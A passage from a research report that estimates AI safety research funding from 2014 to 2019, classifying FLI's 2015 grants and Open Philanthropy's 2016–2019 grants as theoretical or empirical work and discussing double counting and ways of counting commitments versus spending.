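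On this evidence, theory took most of the technical money in 2014 and 2015 under any reasonable assumptions. In 2016 it was probably still ahead, though the FLI grants could reverse that. The 2017 forecast leans towards experiment and may understate experiment's share, because it counts only $450,000 for OpenAI in a year when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what it actually spent, but if it had spent a tenth of that grant on safety experiments during 2017, on top of the $450,000, the empirical share would have been about 65% and theory's about 24%.

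### Totals for 2018 and 2019

The main estimate for the end of the period is $40 million in 2019. It comes from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), a post by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. Many of the field's donors belong to the effective altruism movement. 80,000 Hours puts AI risk at about 10% of the movement's $416 million, but warns that all the figures are "extremely rough" and that nobody had checked them with the people involved.

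80,000 Hours used a quite different method from Farquhar's. It averaged Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019, because large grants often cover three years or more, and made minor adjustments. It then guessed that other donors gave $30 million a year to long-term causes and to building the movement, and divided this among the causes based on its impressions. The result is an average of commitments. It includes policy research but leaves out what companies paid their own safety staff, which was a large part of Farquhar's technical total.

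The $55 million grant that launched CSET in 2019 shows the effect of averaging. The full amount falls in 2019 if grants are counted by date of award, but only $11 million does if they are counted by spending, assuming equal amounts over the grant's five years. A three-year average in effect assigns $18.3 million to each year from 2017 to 2019, although CSET did not exist in 2017 or 2018.

That grant and the $30 million for OpenAI come to $85 million, or about $28 million a year over the three years. If both are in the AI line, they make up about 70% of the $40 million, the best-known total for 2019. That share can't be assigned to theory or experiment, because CSET does policy research and the OpenAI grant was general support.

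This makes it hard to extend the technical split beyond 2017. Half of $40 million would be $20 million a year for theory, which is hard to believe because it is ten times Farquhar's forecast for MIRI's own budget in 2017. Without the two large grants, only about $12 million a year is left. Half of that is $6 million, which isn't absurd given that MIRI's budget had roughly doubled in three years. The split depends almost entirely on whether the OpenAI grant counts as money for safety experiments.

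Two other estimates are close to 80,000 Hours' figure, but both are for 2020, the year after the period ends, and neither splits spending by type of research. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that between $10 million and $50 million went to reducing AI risk that year. Hilton (2022), in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, put the figure at around $50 million.

Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, later added up the grants in the funders' public databases. The newspaper DT Next reported his estimate of a little over $100 million for a single year. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about how much governments should spend, dates that estimate to 2024. His method could be applied to 2018 and 2019, but it would count each grant in full in the year it was awarded, so the totals would reflect when funders made their decisions more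 than when researchers did the work. The method also adds up whole grants without dividing them between theory and experiment, and often only a grant's title shows what the money was for.

These figures do not form a single series because they were calculated by different methods. Giving What We Can's *Beneficial artificial intelligence*, a page for donors, presents them as a trend, from under $2 million in 2014 to nearly $10 million in 2017 and roughly $40 million in 2019. The field surely did grow, but the first two figures count spending, while the third counts commitments and is mostly an average for 2017–2019, so it describes 2017 about as well as it describes 2019. The total for 2017 could therefore be $9 million or something like $40 million, depending on the method, and the apparent fourfold growth from 2017 to 2019 may come more from the change of method than from new money.

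The documentation is therefore best for 2014, when there were two organisations to count and an independent source gives similar budgets. It is fair for 2015 and 2016, apart from the guesses about companies. The only figure for 2017 is a forecast from near the start of the year. The year 2018 is the worst documented, since no published estimate seems to cover it except as part of an average. The total for 2019 is rough and has no technical split.

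### Regranting and double counting

Much of the field's money passed through two or three organisations before it paid for any research. Musk gave FLI $10 million for regranting, as Open Philanthropy noted in its early overview of the area. Some of this money, together with some of Open Philanthropy's own, went through FLI to the Strategic AI Research Centre, a project at FHI. Adding up Musk's gift, FLI's awards and the centre's budget would therefore count some dollars three times.

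Farquhar tried to avoid this by listing the centre only once, as an FHI project, but admitted that he might have missed other cases because there was so much regranting. MIRI may be one of them. The spreadsheet lists its budget and its FLI grant separately, although a charity's budget normally includes what it spends from grants. If so, the 2016 figures include about $90,000 twice. Removing the duplicate lowers theory's share from 39% to 38%.

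The risk of double counting grew after 2017, as more intermediaries began making grants. *Timeline of AI safety* records that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) began giving out money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in 2017, and handed this work to a new Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and has a small committee choose grants, also started in 2017 and made a grant to MIRI in an early 2019 round. By 2022 about 40% of the fund's money came from Open Philanthropy, so the same money could pass from Open Philanthropy to the fund and then to MIRI, and appear in the records of all three. McAleese left Open Philanthropy's grants to the fund out of his count for this reason.

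Counting money at only one point in the funding chain avoids double counting. Counting where the research happens, as Farquhar mostly did, is better for estimating the split between theory and experiment, because researchers decide what kind of work to do. Counting at the first donor is easier and works for a total, but tends to leave the type of research unknown.

Counting labour can cause a similar mistake. 80,000 Hours estimated that 430 highly engaged members of the movement worked on AI, valued each at $100,000 a year, and added the resulting $43 million to the $40 million to get $83 million. That total may make sense as a measure of the movement's resources, but it can't be used as a figure for spending because grants paid some of those people's salaries.

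### Small funders

Small funders often published more about their grants than large ones did. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) write-up lists 13 grants totaling $415,697 and gives the purpose of each, often with several paragraphs on why the fund made the grant.

Two of the grants were clearly for theory. One gave $30,000 to Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel for work on self-reference using category theory and related mathematics, which the fund's manager hoped would advance MIRI's agenda. The other gave $20,000 to Alexander Siegenfeld, a physics student at MIT, who wanted better formal tools for describing complex systems at different scales. Another $74,000 went to training people for technical research: $41,000 to AI Safety Camp, which brings new researchers together to work on projects, and $33,000 to two people to improve their skills. The remaining $291,697, or 70% of the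 round, paid for things outside technical research, including policy work, productivity coaching, a note-taking app and fiction about existential risk.

No grant in the round was clearly for experiments. Of the $124,000 for technical purposes, 40% was for theory and 60% is unclassified, because nobody could know in advance what kind of research the trainees would do. One of the two individuals, Joar Skalse, was using his $10,000 to learn machine learning, which can lead to theoretical work as well as experiments.

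This round may be evidence that this fund still preferred theory in 2019, but it is weak evidence about funders in general. The two theory grants total $50,000, which is roughly the cost of two months of one researcher's work at DeepMind by Farquhar's method. Even several such rounds a year would hardly change the field's totals. BERI's grants and the gifts that MIRI received from people who had made money in cryptocurrency in 2017 could matter more, and any total based only on Open Philanthropy's database will miss both.

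## Classifying the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants

Whether theory or experiment received more money in 2016 depends on $1.17 million of unclassified spending, all from grants FLI awarded in 2015. FLI published a summary of every project it funded, so someone classifying the grants can work out roughly what the money was for.

### The round

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) set aside about $6 million of Elon Musk's $10 million gift for a first round of grants. Its *ai grant results* (2015) reported about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million. FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter of the applicants to write full proposals, and a review panel chose 37 projects.

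Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), promising proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded. FLI also had to spend Musk's money evenly over three years, which made it hard to use the whole budget if any projects lasted only one or two.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has given three different totals for the same 37 grants. *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the original announcement, gives about $7 million, *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives $7.1 million, and *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the current listing, gives $6.5 million. The two earlier figures fit the money available, since Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's grant come to just under $7.2 million. Perhaps FLI never paid some of the grants in full, but this is a guess. The calculations below use $6.5 million, but using $7.1 million would barely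 change theory's share of the technical money.

Five of the 37 grants were not for research projects. The largest gave $1.5 million to Nick Bostrom at Oxford for a centre on AI strategy and policy. The other four, for conferences and education, went to:

- Wendell Wallach, for workshops on controlling autonomous machines ($180,000)
- Anna Salamon of CFAR, for a reasoning workshop for AI students ($111,757)
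- Jacob Steinhardt, for a summer programme for gifted high school students ($88,050)
- Moshe Vardi, for a one-day summit on AI and jobs ($69,000)

These four total $448,807. Adding the centre brings the total to $1,948,807, or 30% of $6.5 million. That leaves about $4.55 million for the 32 research projects, an average of $142,000 each.

### Coding what the applicants promised

This report classifies papers by the evidence for their main claim. Applicants write a grant abstract before they have that evidence, so the coder classifies a grant by the kind of evidence they planned to produce. Projects on law, economics, forecasting or research ethics go into a separate class, policy and ethics. If the abstract doesn't make clear whether proofs or experiments would support the result, the coder leaves the project unclassified.

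Six of the abstracts show how this works.

Benja Fallenstein's project at MIRI is closest to the work critics have in mind. It proposed "toy models" and "formal foundations" for aligned agents, including an agent with no incentive to resist when its programmers try to correct its goals. The project is theoretical because its abstract doesn't mention training any system, though the term "toy models" might suggest experiments.

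Ramana Kumar's project at Cambridge was about agents that improve themselves. Such an agent might try to prove that its successor will be safe before switching to it. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is an obstacle because no consistent and sufficiently strong proof system can prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent system could "prove" that any action is safe. Other researchers had found partial ways around this on paper, and Kumar proposed to implement them in software. The project is theoretical under the definitions used here because the software would not learn from data. It would count as empirical if any running program were treated as an experiment.

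Bas Steunebrink, at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, also proposed to study self-improving systems, but he thought proofs were the wrong approach. In his abstract, he wrote that they rely on idealized assumptions and run into logical obstacles like the one Kumar was working on. He preferred systems that change themselves in small, reversible steps and keep the changes that work in practice. His proposal counts as empirical, and his objection to proofs is much the same as that of the later critics. FLI therefore funded both agent foundations and an explicit alternative to it in the same round.

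Fuxin Li's project at Georgia Tech aimed to predict when a deep network that recognises objects in images will be wrong, partly by measuring how far a new image lies from the data on which the network works well. Li also wanted to explain why training succeeds, which might involve some theory, but the project counts as empirical because the abstract starts from analyses of trained networks.

Owain Evans wanted algorithms that use people's choices to infer what they value, even though people procrastinate and plan badly. He proposed to test the algorithms on real data and compare the results with people's own judgments. He also planned to consider whether this approach could capture all human values. The project counts as empirical because its main claim doesn't depend on that theoretical question, although a second coder could reasonably classify it as mixed.

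Thomas Dietterich's project at Oregon State University is mixed. He wanted AI systems to notice situations their designers did not anticipate. One of his proposed methods extends conformal prediction, a technique that can guarantee, under certain assumptions, how often a system's answers will be wrong. Proving that guarantee is theoretical work, but showing whether the system behaves sensibly when the world changes requires experiments.

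### The grants by number and by dollars

The table below covers all 32 research projects and gives amounts for six. Stuart Russell received $342,727, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, and Vincent Conitzer received $200,000, according to Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer* (2016). Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported $49,310 for her own project. Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk Hopes These Researchers Can Save Us from Superintelligent AI* gives $116,974 for Peter Asaro's. Kaj Sotala received $20,000, the smallest grant of the round. Fallenstein's $250,000 is consistent with Farquhar's 2016 entry for MIRI's FLI grant, given his spending schedule.

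| Lead researcher | Subject | Class | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Aiken | Inference software with formal proofs of correctness | Theoretical | not found |
| Paul Christiano | AI systems that do what their operator would have chosen | Theoretical | not found |
| Benja Fallenstein | Formal foundations for aligned agents | Theoretical | $250,000 |
| Ramana Kumar | Agents that reason about themselves | Theoretical | not found |
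| David Parkes | Economic design of systems with many AIs | Theoretical | not found |
| André Platzer | Formal verification of AI in cars, aircraft and robots | Theoretical | not found |
| Francesca Rossi | Ethical constraints on decisions by humans and machines | Theoretical | not found |
| Adrian Weller | AI agents that police other agents | Theoretical | not found |
| Owain Evans | Inferring preferences from imperfect choices | Empirical | not found |
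| Seth Herd | A neural network with brain-style motivation | Empirical | not found |
| Fuxin Li | Predicting when a deep network will be wrong | Empirical | not found |
| Benjamin Rubinstein | Tools for finding weaknesses in learning systems | Empirical | not found |
| Kaj Sotala | Teaching moral concepts to deep learning systems | Empirical | $20,000 |
| Bas Steunebrink | Testing self-improving systems as they gain experience | Empirical | not found |
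| Manuela Veloso | Robots that explain their actions | Empirical | not found |
| Vincent Conitzer | Building moral judgment into AI | Mixed | $200,000 |
| Thomas Dietterich | Acting safely when something unforeseen happens | Mixed | not found |
| Stefano Ermon | Probabilistic reasoning with guaranteed accuracy | Mixed | not found |
| Percy Liang | Machine learning that is reliable in new conditions | Mixed | not found |
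| Stuart Russell | Aligning a machine's values with people's | Mixed | $342,727 |
| Michael Wellman | How AI traders affect financial stability | Mixed | not found |
| Brian Ziebart | Cautious prediction in unfamiliar situations | Mixed | not found |
| Peter Asaro | Legal liability for autonomous systems | Policy and ethics | $116,974 |
| Seth Baum | Risk analysis of paths to superintelligence | Policy and ethics | not found |
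| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Priorities among AI safety projects | Policy and ethics | not found |
| Katja Grace | Forecasting AI progress | Policy and ethics | $49,310 |
| Heather Roff | Human control of autonomous weapons | Policy and ethics | not found |
| Bart Selman | Whether and how fast AI could become superhuman | Policy and ethics | not found |
| Michael Webb | Tax policy for an automated economy | Policy and ethics | not found |
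| Michael Wooldridge | A code of ethics for AI research | Policy and ethics | not found |
| Long Ouyang | Software that infers what its user means | Unclassified | not found |
| Daniel Weld | Planning systems that respect social norms | Unclassified | not found |

The 26 missing amounts should add up to about $3.57 million, or $137,000 each on average. I used that average for each of those projects in the last column of the next table.

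| Class | Projects | Amounts found | Projects with no amount | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 8 | $250,000 | 7 | $1.21m |
| Empirical | 7 | $20,000 | 6 | $0.84m |
| Mixed | 7 | $542,727 | 5 | $1.23m |
| Policy and ethics | 8 | $166,284 | 6 | $0.99m |
| Unclassified | 2 | none | 2 | $0.27m |
| **All research projects** | **32** | **$979,011** | **26** | **$4.55m** |

These dollar estimates assign most projects the same amount, so they are little more than a count of projects. The known grants range from $20,000 to $342,727, so the true totals for each class could be quite different. The estimate for all technical projects together, about $3.56 million, is easier to check. Farquhar's spreadsheet lists $1.26 million for FLI's technical grants in 2016, including MIRI's, which implies about $3.4 million over the life of the grants.

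Theory accounts for 8 of the 24 technical projects (33%) and about 34% of the estimated funding for technical projects. If all the mixed and unclassified projects counted as theory, its share of the projects would rise to 71%.

Very little of this theory was about idealized agents. Only Fallenstein's and Ramana Kumar's projects clearly fit that description. Among the others, Platzer's project extended a verification tool that researchers had already used on an aircraft collision avoidance system. FLI's call for proposals set the normal maximum for a project at $500,000. Even if Kumar received that much, which is unlikely, the two projects together would have received less than 12% of the round's funding.

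Of the 23 technical projects other than Fallenstein's, seven are theoretical, seven empirical, seven mixed and two unclassified. Dividing the $1.17 million in the same proportions changes the previous section's 2016 split to 47% of all technical spending for theory, 43% for experiment and 8% for mixed work, with 2% still unclassified. Theory was probably slightly ahead, but classifying a few projects differently could reverse this. The corrections to DeepMind's figures would still widen theory's lead.

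Several of the codes are debatable. Selman's project could count as theory because he planned to use the mathematics of computation, but his aim was to make a forecast. Wellman's combines game theory with simulated traders, and it might also count as policy research because he hoped to improve market rules. Rossi's is mainly about logical frameworks but also mentions learning ethical principles. A second coder should code all 32 abstracts before anyone relies on a difference of one or two projects.

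A project's later work can also change its code. Conitzer's project looks clearly mixed. Kumar reported that by September 2016 Conitzer's team had used machine learning to predict people's moral ratings, surveyed people about decisions by computers, and developed a new concept in game theory with a supporting proof. The code for Steunebrink's project seems less certain, because the papers on FLI's list that seem to come from it include "About Understanding" and "Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory", which sound more like conceptual work than experiments.

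### Small budgets and the shortage of deep learning

Deep learning is the stated main subject of only two abstracts, Li's and Sotala's. GiveWell wrote at the time that deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the funded projects.

FLI told finalists that it expected a much higher success rate for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 ones, and a still higher rate for $100,000 projects. Some applicants from leading institutions then withdrew strong proposals, and GiveWell thought that the pressure to ask for less may have contributed, though it never had the chance to ask them why. If GiveWell was right, the awards understate interest in experiments on deep learning.

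The budgets were small. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) found that many of the projects lasted three years and averaged about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect to pay for one graduate student. A theorist can do a lot with that, but it would not pay for a team of engineers. In its call for proposals, FLI also expected only about 50% of the money to go to computer science, with 20% for policy, 15% for law, ethics and economics, and 15% for education. By the estimates above, technical projects received 55%, the Oxford centre 23%, policy and ethics projects 15%, and conferences and education 7%.

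### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy reviewed the round a year and a half after the projects began. It thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine others were promising enough that it might have funded them itself. Its review did not name most projects, to avoid unfairly damaging anyone's reputation, so these judgments can't be matched to the codes in the table.

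Dario Amodei, who was advising Open Philanthropy, sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second stage. Ten did, probably because of him, and four of those received grants. Amodei was later the first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), so someone who wanted more research on machine learning systems had some say in the selection. But he affected perhaps only four of the 37 grants, and nobody has said which four.

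Open Philanthropy also estimated that about eight of the projects would have missed the funding cutoff without its money, although FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other budgets. After a year, six of the eight seemed to have gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected.

The review cites FLI's figure of 43 peer-reviewed papers from the round, which is probably a little too high. FLI's own list has 43 numbered publications, but it labels at least five of them as technical reports, working papers or preprints. At least five of the 43 come from MIRI researchers, including the paper now known as "Logical Induction". Those five make up 12% of the list, while the MIRI team received about 4% of the money. The comparison overstates MIRI's output per grant dollar because MIRI had other funding, but here again counting papers makes theory look bigger than counting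 dollars does.

### Relabelled work

Some of the projects may not have been safety research in any meaningful sense, which is the most serious problem the review raises for classifying the grants. Open Philanthropy had become more concerned about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" but in practice continue work the researchers would have done anyway.

The narrow boundary relies on stated aims, which is a problem for the FLI grants. FLI limited funding to work that would make AI more robust or beneficial, and gave priority to work that would still matter if AI far surpassed its current abilities. Applicants therefore had a reason to describe their research in these terms whether or not it had changed. Their statements are weaker evidence of their aims than the same words on the website of an organisation founded before this funding was available.

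FLI expected projects to start in September 2015, but its list includes at least six papers from two conferences held in January and February 2016. Researchers have to submit papers months before a conference, so much of this work was probably under way before the grants began. The list also includes a 2013 technical report on self-improving systems, Steunebrink's subject. Some grantees were therefore continuing an existing line of research, but this doesn't show that anyone misled FLI. Ermon, for instance, has four papers on the list about general methods for probabilistic reasoning, which is what his abstract proposed.

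Correcting for relabelling could raise or lower theory's share. Suppose that six of the 24 technical projects were relabelled and should be excluded. If all six were empirical, mixed or unclassified, theory's share would rise from 33% to 44%. If they were the six theoretical projects other than Fallenstein's and Ramana Kumar's, it would fall to 11%. Removing only experimental projects would be a mistake, because academics who work on verification or economic theory can relabel their research as easily as those who train networks. Fallenstein's and Kumar's projects are the least likely to have been relabelled, because few people outside AI safety worked on the problems they address. So relabelling probably makes agent foundations look like a smaller part of the round than it was, but removing the six projects would only raise its share of the technical projects from 8% to 11%.

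Open Philanthropy raised a separate doubt about eight grants to people and organisations in the effective altruism community, because it thought the recipients were somewhat likely to do similar projects without the money. These projects should stay in the count because the people involved were clearly trying to reduce risks from AI, even if much of the research would have happened anyway.

A good test for relabelling would be to compare the topics of each grantee's papers from the three years before the grant with those from the three years after. Until someone does this, it is best to report the split both with all 24 technical projects and without those whose later papers look much like their earlier ones.

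FLI held a smaller round in 2018. Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000, mainly to run a request for proposals for technical research on risks from advanced AI, probably for that round. If so, the 2018 round left out the policy and education work that took up nearly half of the 2015 money, which would make its total easier to use. Someone would still have to classify its abstracts to find out whether the balance had moved towards experiments.

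## Classifying Open Philanthropy's grants, 2016–2019

FLI divided about $6.5 million among 37 grants. Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder from 2016, concentrated its money much more. In the table below, the 11 grants with known amounts total $101.7 million, and 84% of that went to OpenAI and CSET. The balance between theory and experiment therefore depends mostly on how one classifies a few large grants.

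### The grants

The easiest place to start is the *Grants Database* of Good Ventures, the foundation that set up Open Philanthropy with GiveWell. It lists 2,289 grants in a single file, with a topic, date and amount for each. Filtering by topic is better than filtering by recipient. FHI, for example, received $115,652 in September 2016 for biosecurity, not AI safety.

A dated copy of the file is also useful, because the records can change. Open Philanthropy updated the amount of its 2019 grant to MIRI after first publishing it. The records can also disagree. Good Ventures' *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* dates that grant to May 2017, while Open Philanthropy dates it to July. This difference doesn't affect annual totals, but a similar one would for a grant made around New Year.

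| Recipient | Awarded | Amount | Term | Research type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | August 2016 | $500,000 | not found | General support |
| CHAI | August 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years | Unclassified |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30,000,000 | 3 years | General support |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA) | July 2017 | $2,400,000 | 4 years | Probably empirical |
| BERI, for work with CHAI | July 2017 | not found | not found | Unclassified |
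| MIRI | October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | General support |
| Scholarships for two AI researchers | 2018 | about $159,000 | 2 years | Training |
| MIRI, for retraining programmers | 2018 | $150,000 | not found | Training |
| AI Fellows, 2018 class | 2018 | not found | not found | Training |
| CSET | January 2019 | $55,000,000 | 5 years | Strategy |
| BERI, for work with CHAI | January 2019 | not found | not found | Unclassified |
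| MIRI | 2019 | not found | not found | General support |
| AI Fellows, 2019 class | 2019 | $2,325,000 | not found | Training |
| BERI, for work with CHAI | 2019 | $705,000 | 2 years | Unclassified |
| UC Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt's group | December 2019 | $1,111,000 | 3 years | Probably empirical |
| Stanford machine learning researchers | 2016–2019 | not found | not found | Probably empirical |
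| Ought, a non-profit research group | 2016–2019 | not found | not found | Unclassified |
| FHI | 2016–2019 | not found | not found | Strategy |

The table leaves out Open Philanthropy's $100,000 for a later FLI round, most of which FLI was to pass on to researchers.

80,000 Hours estimates an average of $40 million a year for 2017–2019, or $120 million in total. The table accounts for $95.6 million of that. If the estimate is right, the missing amounts from those years total at most about $24 million, and probably less, because the $120 million includes other donors' money. Even with another $24 million, OpenAI and CSET would still have about two thirds of the total, but the shares of the smaller grants are much less certain.

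The table codes three grants as probably empirical, all to machine learning groups, and gives amounts for two of them. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) describes support for Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. Bengio had proposed some projects but could spend the money on any AI safety research that looked promising, so the code is based on his laboratory's usual work. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* reproduces the description of Steinhardt's grant, which was to pay for students working on "robustness, value learning, aggregating preferences, and other areas of machine learning". This code is not certain either, because aggregating preferences could well be theoretical work.

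CHAI is harder to code. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* lists topics the centre might study, from learning people's values from text and video, which suggests experiments, to conceptual questions about ideal value systems, which suggest theory. The "mixed" code is for work in which a proof and an experiment support the same claim, so it doesn't fit this grant. A centre that publishes both theoretical and empirical papers divides its budget between them, and the grant's terms don't show how. The 2019 grant to BERI has the same problem on a smaller scale. It was for one year of support for machine learning researchers and two years of support for CHAI, but Open Philanthropy didn't say how much was for each.

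No grant in the table was restricted to theoretical research. Open Philanthropy funded theory mostly through general support to MIRI.

### What the OpenAI grant bought

The $30 million for OpenAI was by far the largest grant to an organisation doing technical research, but *OpenAI general support* (2017) shows that Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from paying for safety experiments. The partnership began with the grant, and through it Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and oversaw its safety and governance work with one other board member. Open Philanthropy thought that general support for OpenAI would probably do some good too, but the case for the grant "hinges on" the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety.

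OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this grant instead. A grant restricted to safety research would have been much easier to classify, since most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art in AI.

The size of the grant also had little to do with the cost of experiments. Open Philanthropy thought that AI able to transform society might arrive within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably matter far more than organisations working only on risk. It preferred being able to respond to many possible futures over backing any particular line of research. It also took into account that OpenAI had other large sources of money, so the grant would not make it too dependent on one funder.

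Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant to OpenAI was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. That fits the known amounts, since the grants to FLI in 2015 and to MIRI and CHAI in 2016 total only $7.2 million. Hoffman argued that the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, which mainly gained validation as an AI safety organisation. If he was right, the grant may have funded only research that would have happened anyway.

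Outsiders can't easily tell what the board seat achieved. A commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a forum discussion, recalls that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time and energy on safety and governance, but adds that it is hard to establish what difference a board member made. Open Philanthropy's own account isn't independent. The organization disclosed that OpenAI staff reviewed the account before publication, and that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

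I would count only part of the $30 million as empirical safety spending. At the $300,000 per researcher that Farquhar assumed, $10 million a year would pay for 33 people working on safety, but he counted only one and a half at OpenAI in 2016. I would still count some of the money because OpenAI ran safety experiments in this period, including the ones with human preferences that Christiano and Amodei worked on.

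A better approach is to count as AI safety spending only the part of the grant that could have paid for the safety team. If the team averaged five people over the three years (an invented number), it would have cost $4.5 million, or 15% of the grant. The other $25.5 million would have paid for work outside the narrow boundary. This still assumes that the grant covered the team's whole cost, although OpenAI had other money and might have employed the same people without the grant.

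Counting even a small part of the OpenAI grant as empirical could reverse the comparison with theory. Among the grants with known amounts, MIRI's two for general support total $4.25 million, and the two coded as probably empirical total $3.51 million. The $739,000 gap is 2.5% of the OpenAI grant, or about $246,000 a year, which is less than the assumed cost of one OpenAI researcher. Including the missing 2019 grant to MIRI would raise that percentage by one point for every $300,000, while including the missing Stanford money would lower it.

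### Commitments and spending by year

A tally of commitments assigns the whole grant to the year of the award. The simplest way to estimate spending is to divide the grant equally among the years of its term, starting with the year of the award.

- **OpenAI:** $30,000,000 / 3 = $10,000,000 a year, in 2017, 2018 and 2019.
- **CHAI:** $5,555,550 / 5 = $1,111,110 a year, from 2016 to 2020. Four of the five parts, or $4,444,440, fall within the period.

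The next table does the same for all 11 grants with known amounts. The assumed duration is one year each for MIRI's 2016 grant and the retraining grant, and five years for the 2019 fellowships, roughly the length of an American doctorate.

| | Counted as commitments | Spread over the term |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $6.06m | $1.61m |
| 2017 | $36.15m | $12.96m |
| 2018 | $0.31m | $13.19m |
| 2019 | $59.14m | $25.23m |
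| After 2019 | none | $48.66m |

Counting grants in the year they were committed makes funding appear to collapse in 2018, although OpenAI, CHAI, MIRI and the Montreal researchers were all still receiving money. Recorded commitments for 2018 total $0.31 million. The true figure is higher because the amount for that year's AI Fellows is missing, but the fall would be misleading even if that amount were included. Nearly half of all the money committed, $48.7 million, was for work after 2019, and $44 million of that was for CSET.

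Spreading each grant evenly across calendar years is only an approximation. Counting by months would put $8.3 million of the OpenAI grant in 2017 instead of $10 million, and $1.7 million in 2020. It would put $463,000 of the CHAI grant in 2016 instead of $1.11 million. The even method also assigns $370,000 of Steinhardt's grant to 2019, although he received it in December and can hardly have spent any of it by the end of the year.

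New centres also tend to grow. Stuart Russell told Open Philanthropy that CHAI, if fully funded, could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance that, two years later, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Dividing the CHAI grant evenly across its years therefore probably assigns too much to the early ones, and the same is likely true for CSET. Award dates and amounts are enough to track commitments, but actual spending figures would have to come from the recipients' accounts.

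Spreading each grant over the years it covers is the better way to judge what researchers were doing in 2014–2019. Counting the full amount when it was committed better shows what the funder wanted at the time.

### With and without the two largest grants

The table below shows the shares under both methods, with and without OpenAI and CSET. It combines CHAI's own grant with the BERI grant for work with CHAI. Percentages may not add to 100 because of rounding.

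| | Commitments, all | Commitments, without the two | Spread, all | Spread, without the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30% | – | 57% | – |
| CSET | 54% | – | 21% | – |
| MIRI general support | 4% | 26% | 8% | 35% |
| CHAI | 6% | 38% | 9% | 40% |
| Montreal and Steinhardt | 3% | 21% | 4% | 18% |
| Training | 3% | 16% | 1% | 6% |
| **Total, 2016–2019** | **$101.7m** | **$16.7m** | **$53.0m** | **$12.0m** |

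MIRI's share ranges from 4% to 35% without any grant being reclassified. A reader could cite the first column to argue that Open Philanthropy barely supported theory, or the last to argue the reverse. Spreading raises MIRI's share because it assigns all the money from MIRI's two grants to 2016–2019, whereas much of the money for Montreal, Steinhardt and the fellows was for later years.

A comparison of theory and experiment should exclude CSET, which Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes as a think tank for policy analysis. Open Philanthropy said the grant was large partly because starting a new centre requires a long commitment.

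Excluding OpenAI completely is harder to justify, because some of its work was technical safety research. With only CSET excluded, OpenAI accounts for 64% of the remaining commitments, MIRI for 9%, and Montreal and Steinhardt together for 8%. The best approach is to report results with and without OpenAI, and to add an estimate that counts only its safety team.

With the invented team of five included, the comparison covers $21.2 million in commitments. Experiment accounts for 38%, MIRI for 20%, and CHAI and training for the remaining 42%. Experiment is ahead of MIRI, but theory could come first if CHAI's money were split differently.

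### General support and fellowships

Classifying MIRI's $4.25 million as theory requires evidence beyond the terms of the grants. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* describes the larger grant, $3.75 million over three years, which was not restricted to one programme. Counting it as theory is reasonable because agent foundations had been MIRI's main focus, but some of the money may have gone to the machine learning project that MIRI began in 2016. If less than about 83% of the $4.25 million paid for theory, theory would have received less than the $3.51 million for Montreal and Steinhardt. The share spent on theory also depends on how much of the machine learning project was itself theoretical.

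Training grants are hard to classify because they fund people before anyone knows what research they will produce. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* describes the retraining grant as funding stipends and guidance for programmers who were considering a move into AI risk. MIRI ran the programme, but participants could have gone on to work anywhere, so that alone is not enough to count the money as agent foundations. The scholarships in Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships — Scholarship Support (2018)* paid two researchers' tuition and living expenses to help the field of technical safety grow, but they too give little indication of the kind of research that followed.

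The fellowships matter more because they are larger. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* puts the 2019 class at $2,325,000, almost as much as the whole Montreal grant. Most machine learning students run experiments, but that isn't enough to classify this money as empirical, because a fellow might prove theorems or do good machine learning research that has little to do with safety. The proper check is to classify the papers each fellow wrote during the fellowship, first by whether they fall within the boundary and then as theory or experiment.

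The table below shows how much these choices matter for commitments. All its figures exclude CSET.

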